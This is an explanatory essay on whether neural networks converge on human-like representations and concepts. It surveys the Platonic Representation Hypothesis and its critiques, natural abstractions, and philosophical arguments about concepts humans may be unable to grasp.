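The first reason is close to a logical truth, but a shrinking set of methods can still have many members, and none of them has to be the human one. The second assumes that a single best representation exists. The third depends on what is simple for a network. Adding with cosines on five dials was evidently simple for Nanda's network, but few people would call it the simplest way to add.

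The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of one world, and Huh and colleagues suggest that networks trained on either will come to represent the statistics of that world. They prove a version of this for an idealised case, in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Some networks learn by telling things that occur together from random pairs. The best such network gives items a and b a similarity of

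log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

plus a constant. If snow appears in 2% of scenes but in 20% of scenes with skis, the similarity of snow and skis is log 10, or about 2.3. Because each picture matches one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, and so are the similarities.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect a network given less information to match one given more, but only up to some limit.

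### Counting shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran an image network on the pictures and a language model on the captions. For each item, they listed the k items that each network represented most similarly, with k = 10. If A is the image network's list and B is the language model's, the score for that item is

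|A ∩ B| / k,

which is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. They then averaged the scores over all the items. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16, meaning that the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong agreement or weak.

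Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger networks can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures rise with the number of units in a layer, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck.

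They corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the items, so that each picture had the wrong caption, and rerunning the whole analysis. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. Most of the convergence then disappeared on measures that compare the overall layout of two representations. On one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

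Even the agreement on neighbours was coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures. Pairs of image networks, or pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. In a small collection, the closest match for a picture of a car may be any other car, so both networks select it. In a large one, the image network can select a car in the same pose, while the language model can select a caption about the same model of car.

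The score held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, whatever its size. With 15 million pairs, that is 150,000 neighbours, and agreement on that many means little more than agreement on broad categories. The original test used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it was measuring the same coarse agreement.

Lengthening the captions improved agreement between language models and image networks only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, and agreement remained well below the level between two image networks. The earlier trend, in which better language models matched image networks more closely, has not clearly continued with newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. Those that beat the original study's strongest model on reasoning and knowledge tests matched image networks less closely than the trend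 predicted. The trend partly held on two older tests of language prediction and common sense.

Part of the dispute is over what would count as convergence. Gröger and colleagues contrast local with global agreement, but *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that their measures also differ in another way, since some compare which items are neighbours and others compare distances. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), when no item is equally far from two others, agreement on the k nearest neighbours for every k is equivalent to agreement on every question of the form "is A closer to B or to C?" Neighbour lists can therefore capture global structure if researchers check lists of every length.

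*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters state which differences between networks they will ignore. If they allow any linear transformation, 1,024 items described by several thousand numbers each will nearly always match perfectly, even when the networks are unrelated. But if they require all the distances to be equal, networks of different designs will hardly ever match.

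A high similarity score wouldn't settle what the networks represent either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, a unit might respond to horses and, on dark nights, to cows. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse, or cow on a dark night" and always be right. The correlation between the unit's activity and the animals fits both descriptions. Similarly, two skin-cancer programs could agree closely because both were detecting rulers in the photos.

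These tests also don't compare a network with a person. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) says that if the hypothesis is true, larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models trained on several kinds of data should all match brain activity better. These predictions only rank models against each other, so even if they all held, the best model could still match brain activity poorly.

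The agreement that remains could also arise because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so human interests had already shaped what both networks learned from. A system that learns without human examples would be a better test, but Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, and allow that a specialised system might work best with representations "detached from reality". The hypothesis therefore makes no clear prediction about Go and chess programs, which provide some of the best evidence of unfamiliar methods.

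### Natural abstractions

The AI researcher John Wentworth proposes that convergence comes from the structure of the world rather than from networks. Most details of one part of the world make no difference far away. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure are usually enough to predict its effect on anything outside the room. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds will arrive at approximately the same ones.

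The evidence from game programs is mixed. AlphaZero learned relative values for the chess pieces close to the conventional ones without seeing a human game, as we would expect if methods converge. But KataGo apparently lacks the general concept of a living group, which Go beginners learn early.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that some concepts must carry over from one learner to another. Suppose two learners each watch 10,000 flips of a bent coin and explain them by some hidden quantity. The first learner's quantity accounts for everything the two halves of the record have in common, so once you know it, the first 5,000 flips don't help you predict the last 5,000. You can work out the second learner's quantity from either half alone. The two halves therefore have the second quantity in common, so the first quantity must contain it.

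The coin's bias passes both tests, at least approximately, since 5,000 flips are enough to estimate it to within a percentage point or two. The result of the first flip doesn't, because it can't be inferred from the last 5,000 flips. A learner who remembers that result may know something that can't be expressed in the other learner's terms.

The theorem assumes that both learners already make the same predictions. A machine that outperforms people presumably predicts some things better than they do, so the guarantee is weakest in the cases that matter most here. The theorem also guarantees only the existence of a translation, which could be far too complicated for a person to use.

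*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes the more modest view that minds could arrive at the same concepts when they learn in similar surroundings under similar pressures, and stop doing so when the pressures change. Sharks, dolphins and extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs look alike for a similar reason: their ancestors were very different, but swimming fast favours that shape. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. It would explain why networks trained on human photographs and texts share broad categories, and why programs that play only against themselves can value a chess rook as people do but lack the human idea of a living ring in Go. Its weakness is that it can explain almost any result afterwards, unless someone says in advance which pressures matter.

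### Similar representations, different procedures

*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes weak universality, in which networks share an algorithm but encode it differently, from strong universality, in which their representations converge too. But even networks whose representations converged completely might use different algorithms. The clock and pizza networks both placed numbers on circles and then combined them differently.

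The reverse also happens. Koepke and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which networks agreed in function although their representations didn't line up.

Model stitching comes closer to testing how a network uses a representation. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple fitted layer and check whether the combined network works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls this a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable. Success shows that the second network's late layers can use what the first network's early layers produce, but the first network's own late layers may use it differently.

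### Concepts beyond human reach

If learners don't have to converge, a machine could have concepts that people lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the set of concepts a machine uses C_M and the set a person understands C_H. The person could learn some of the concepts that are in C_M but not in C_H, given effort and a good explanation. The rest, C_A, are alien concepts, which affect what the machine does but which people fundamentally can't comprehend.

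Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand everything important in the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, given enough time, concise explanations, and aids to memory and thought. In a weaker version, people can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they give no arguments for the principle's truth.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. One general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory, so perhaps one general-purpose explainer can understand any other. The analogy is weak because someone can imitate a process step by step without understanding it. They also don't define the class of intelligences the principle covers, so a defender could dismiss any counterexample by placing the machine in question outside the class.

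Their account of explanation suggests a better reason for optimism. A network that works on new cases must have learned some regularity, which can be described more briefly than by listing every case. But that description may still be too long for people to grasp. A language model with eight billion weights, for example, is far more compact than the text it learned from but much too long for anyone to read with understanding. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, compressing a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand.

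### Davidson, McGinn and Humphreys

Three philosophers have given general arguments about the limits of understanding, none of them with present-day networks in mind.

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a way of thinking we could never translate makes no sense. To interpret a stranger's speech, we have to assume that most of the stranger's beliefs are true by our own standards. We have no reason to think something is speech if we can't interpret any of it, and when we can interpret most of it, the rest may be ordinary disagreement. Davidson imagines a friend who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", a similar boat whose rear mast stands further back. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use the word differently.

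Davidson's yawl example applies well to machines. When AlphaZero gives up material, it might have a different concept of advantage, or the usual concept and a different estimate of what material is worth. Schut and colleagues favour the second reading. Davidson's other point applies less well, because a Go program's wins show its competence before anyone interprets it. The learning rule that Oh and colleagues' system discovered makes predictions that improve results, although nobody can yet say exactly what it predicts. So there can be good evidence that a machine has a useful concept before anyone can translate it. People can also learn a concept that they can't translate into terms they already have. Physicists, for example, had no word that meant "entropy" until they introduced the concept and taught it to each other.

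In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn defended the possibility Davidson had rejected. He called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't reach that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so there is no reason to think people can grasp everything. He thought human minds were closed to whatever connects the brain with consciousness, because we observe consciousness through introspection and the brain through the senses, and neither shows us both.

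His comparison with other animals makes it plausible that human understanding has limits, but it doesn't show that any particular machine has exceeded them. His more specific argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because researchers can observe both a network's internal activity and its behaviour, and can change one to see what happens to the other. The comparison with monkeys also has a weak point, because a monkey can't wonder what an electron is, while people can at least ask what an unexplained pattern in a network responds to and run experiments to find out.

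Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the elements that matter for knowledge of it. It is essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. On one reading, every large network is essentially opaque to humans. An eight-billion-weight model does roughly eight billion multiplications to produce one token, and a person checking one per second would need about 250 years.

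But the same is true of a large weather simulation, even when people understand its physics well. Opacity in this sense concerns the number of steps, not the strangeness of the ideas. It also depends on which elements matter. Nanda and colleagues didn't have to follow every multiplication in their small network once they had found the dials.

### Length, words and grasp

These arguments conflate three obstacles to understanding a method: it may have too many steps for a person to survey, it may use a concept that has no word, or it may use a concept that no person could form.

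Griffiths describes how people already deal with the first. Writing preserves results beyond one lifetime, and division of labour lets each person specialise. Computers can also check long arguments and help shorten them. It is less clear who understands the result when a hundred people each understand one part. It is probably enough for someone to know what each part contributes and how the parts fit together, since nobody expects one engineer to know every component of an aircraft.

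Specialists can divide a method among themselves only if it has parts that can be understood separately. Griffiths's argument suggests that people divide problems because their computing power is limited, so the methods of a machine with more computing power may have no natural parts. Thompson's circuit had cells that affected the output even though no connection led from them to it, which made it hard to assign one cell to one specialist. Some methods may also have no pattern beyond the list of their cases. Neither people nor any other mind could understand such a method, because it would have no pattern to understand.

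A missing word is easier to remedy. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes having a word for a concept from having a representation of it. The grandmasters got better at using chess concepts that had no names, which someone could have named afterwards. Computers can help by producing as many examples as a learner needs, including pairs that differ only in the new concept.

Examples won't help if people can't perceive the difference. People can't see the tiny alterations in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs, although these help a network tell cats from dogs. A computer could amplify the alterations until they were visible, but people might then see only noise. That would suggest either that the third obstacle applies or that nobody has yet found a good way to display the pattern.

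Some psychological evidence suggests a limit on how many interacting variables people can grasp. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. They chose this task because it was hard to split into smaller parts. Accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five it was no better than chance. A machine concept that depended on 20 variables in this way might be impossible for anyone to hold in mind.

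Even so, people might reach it indirectly. Mathematicians use algebra to reason reliably about spaces with 20 dimensions, though no one can picture them. Whether this counts as grasping them depends on what the understanding is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that how good an explanation is depends on what someone wants to do with it, and a doctor who only has to recognise a pattern needs less than a physicist who wants to derive it.

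No single observation could establish that people can't form a concept, because every failed lesson has other possible explanations. Proving mathematically that the concept has no short description is also difficult. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, for any consistent set of axioms, there is a length beyond which the axioms can't prove that a particular object has no shorter description. Most long strings of digits have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. So it is possible to know that incompressible objects are common without being able to prove that a given large one is incompressible. Trained networks aren't random strings, but anyone who tried to prove that a particular network's method was too complex for people would face the same difficulty.

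Evidence that people cannot grasp a machine's concept would have to build up gradually. The best case would be a concept that other networks learn easily from examples and that changes the machine's choices when researchers alter it. Capable people would stop improving at it, however it was taught or displayed, while they continued to learn other concepts from the same machine. It would also help if the concept combined more variables than people can manage and every attempt to divide it into parts had failed.
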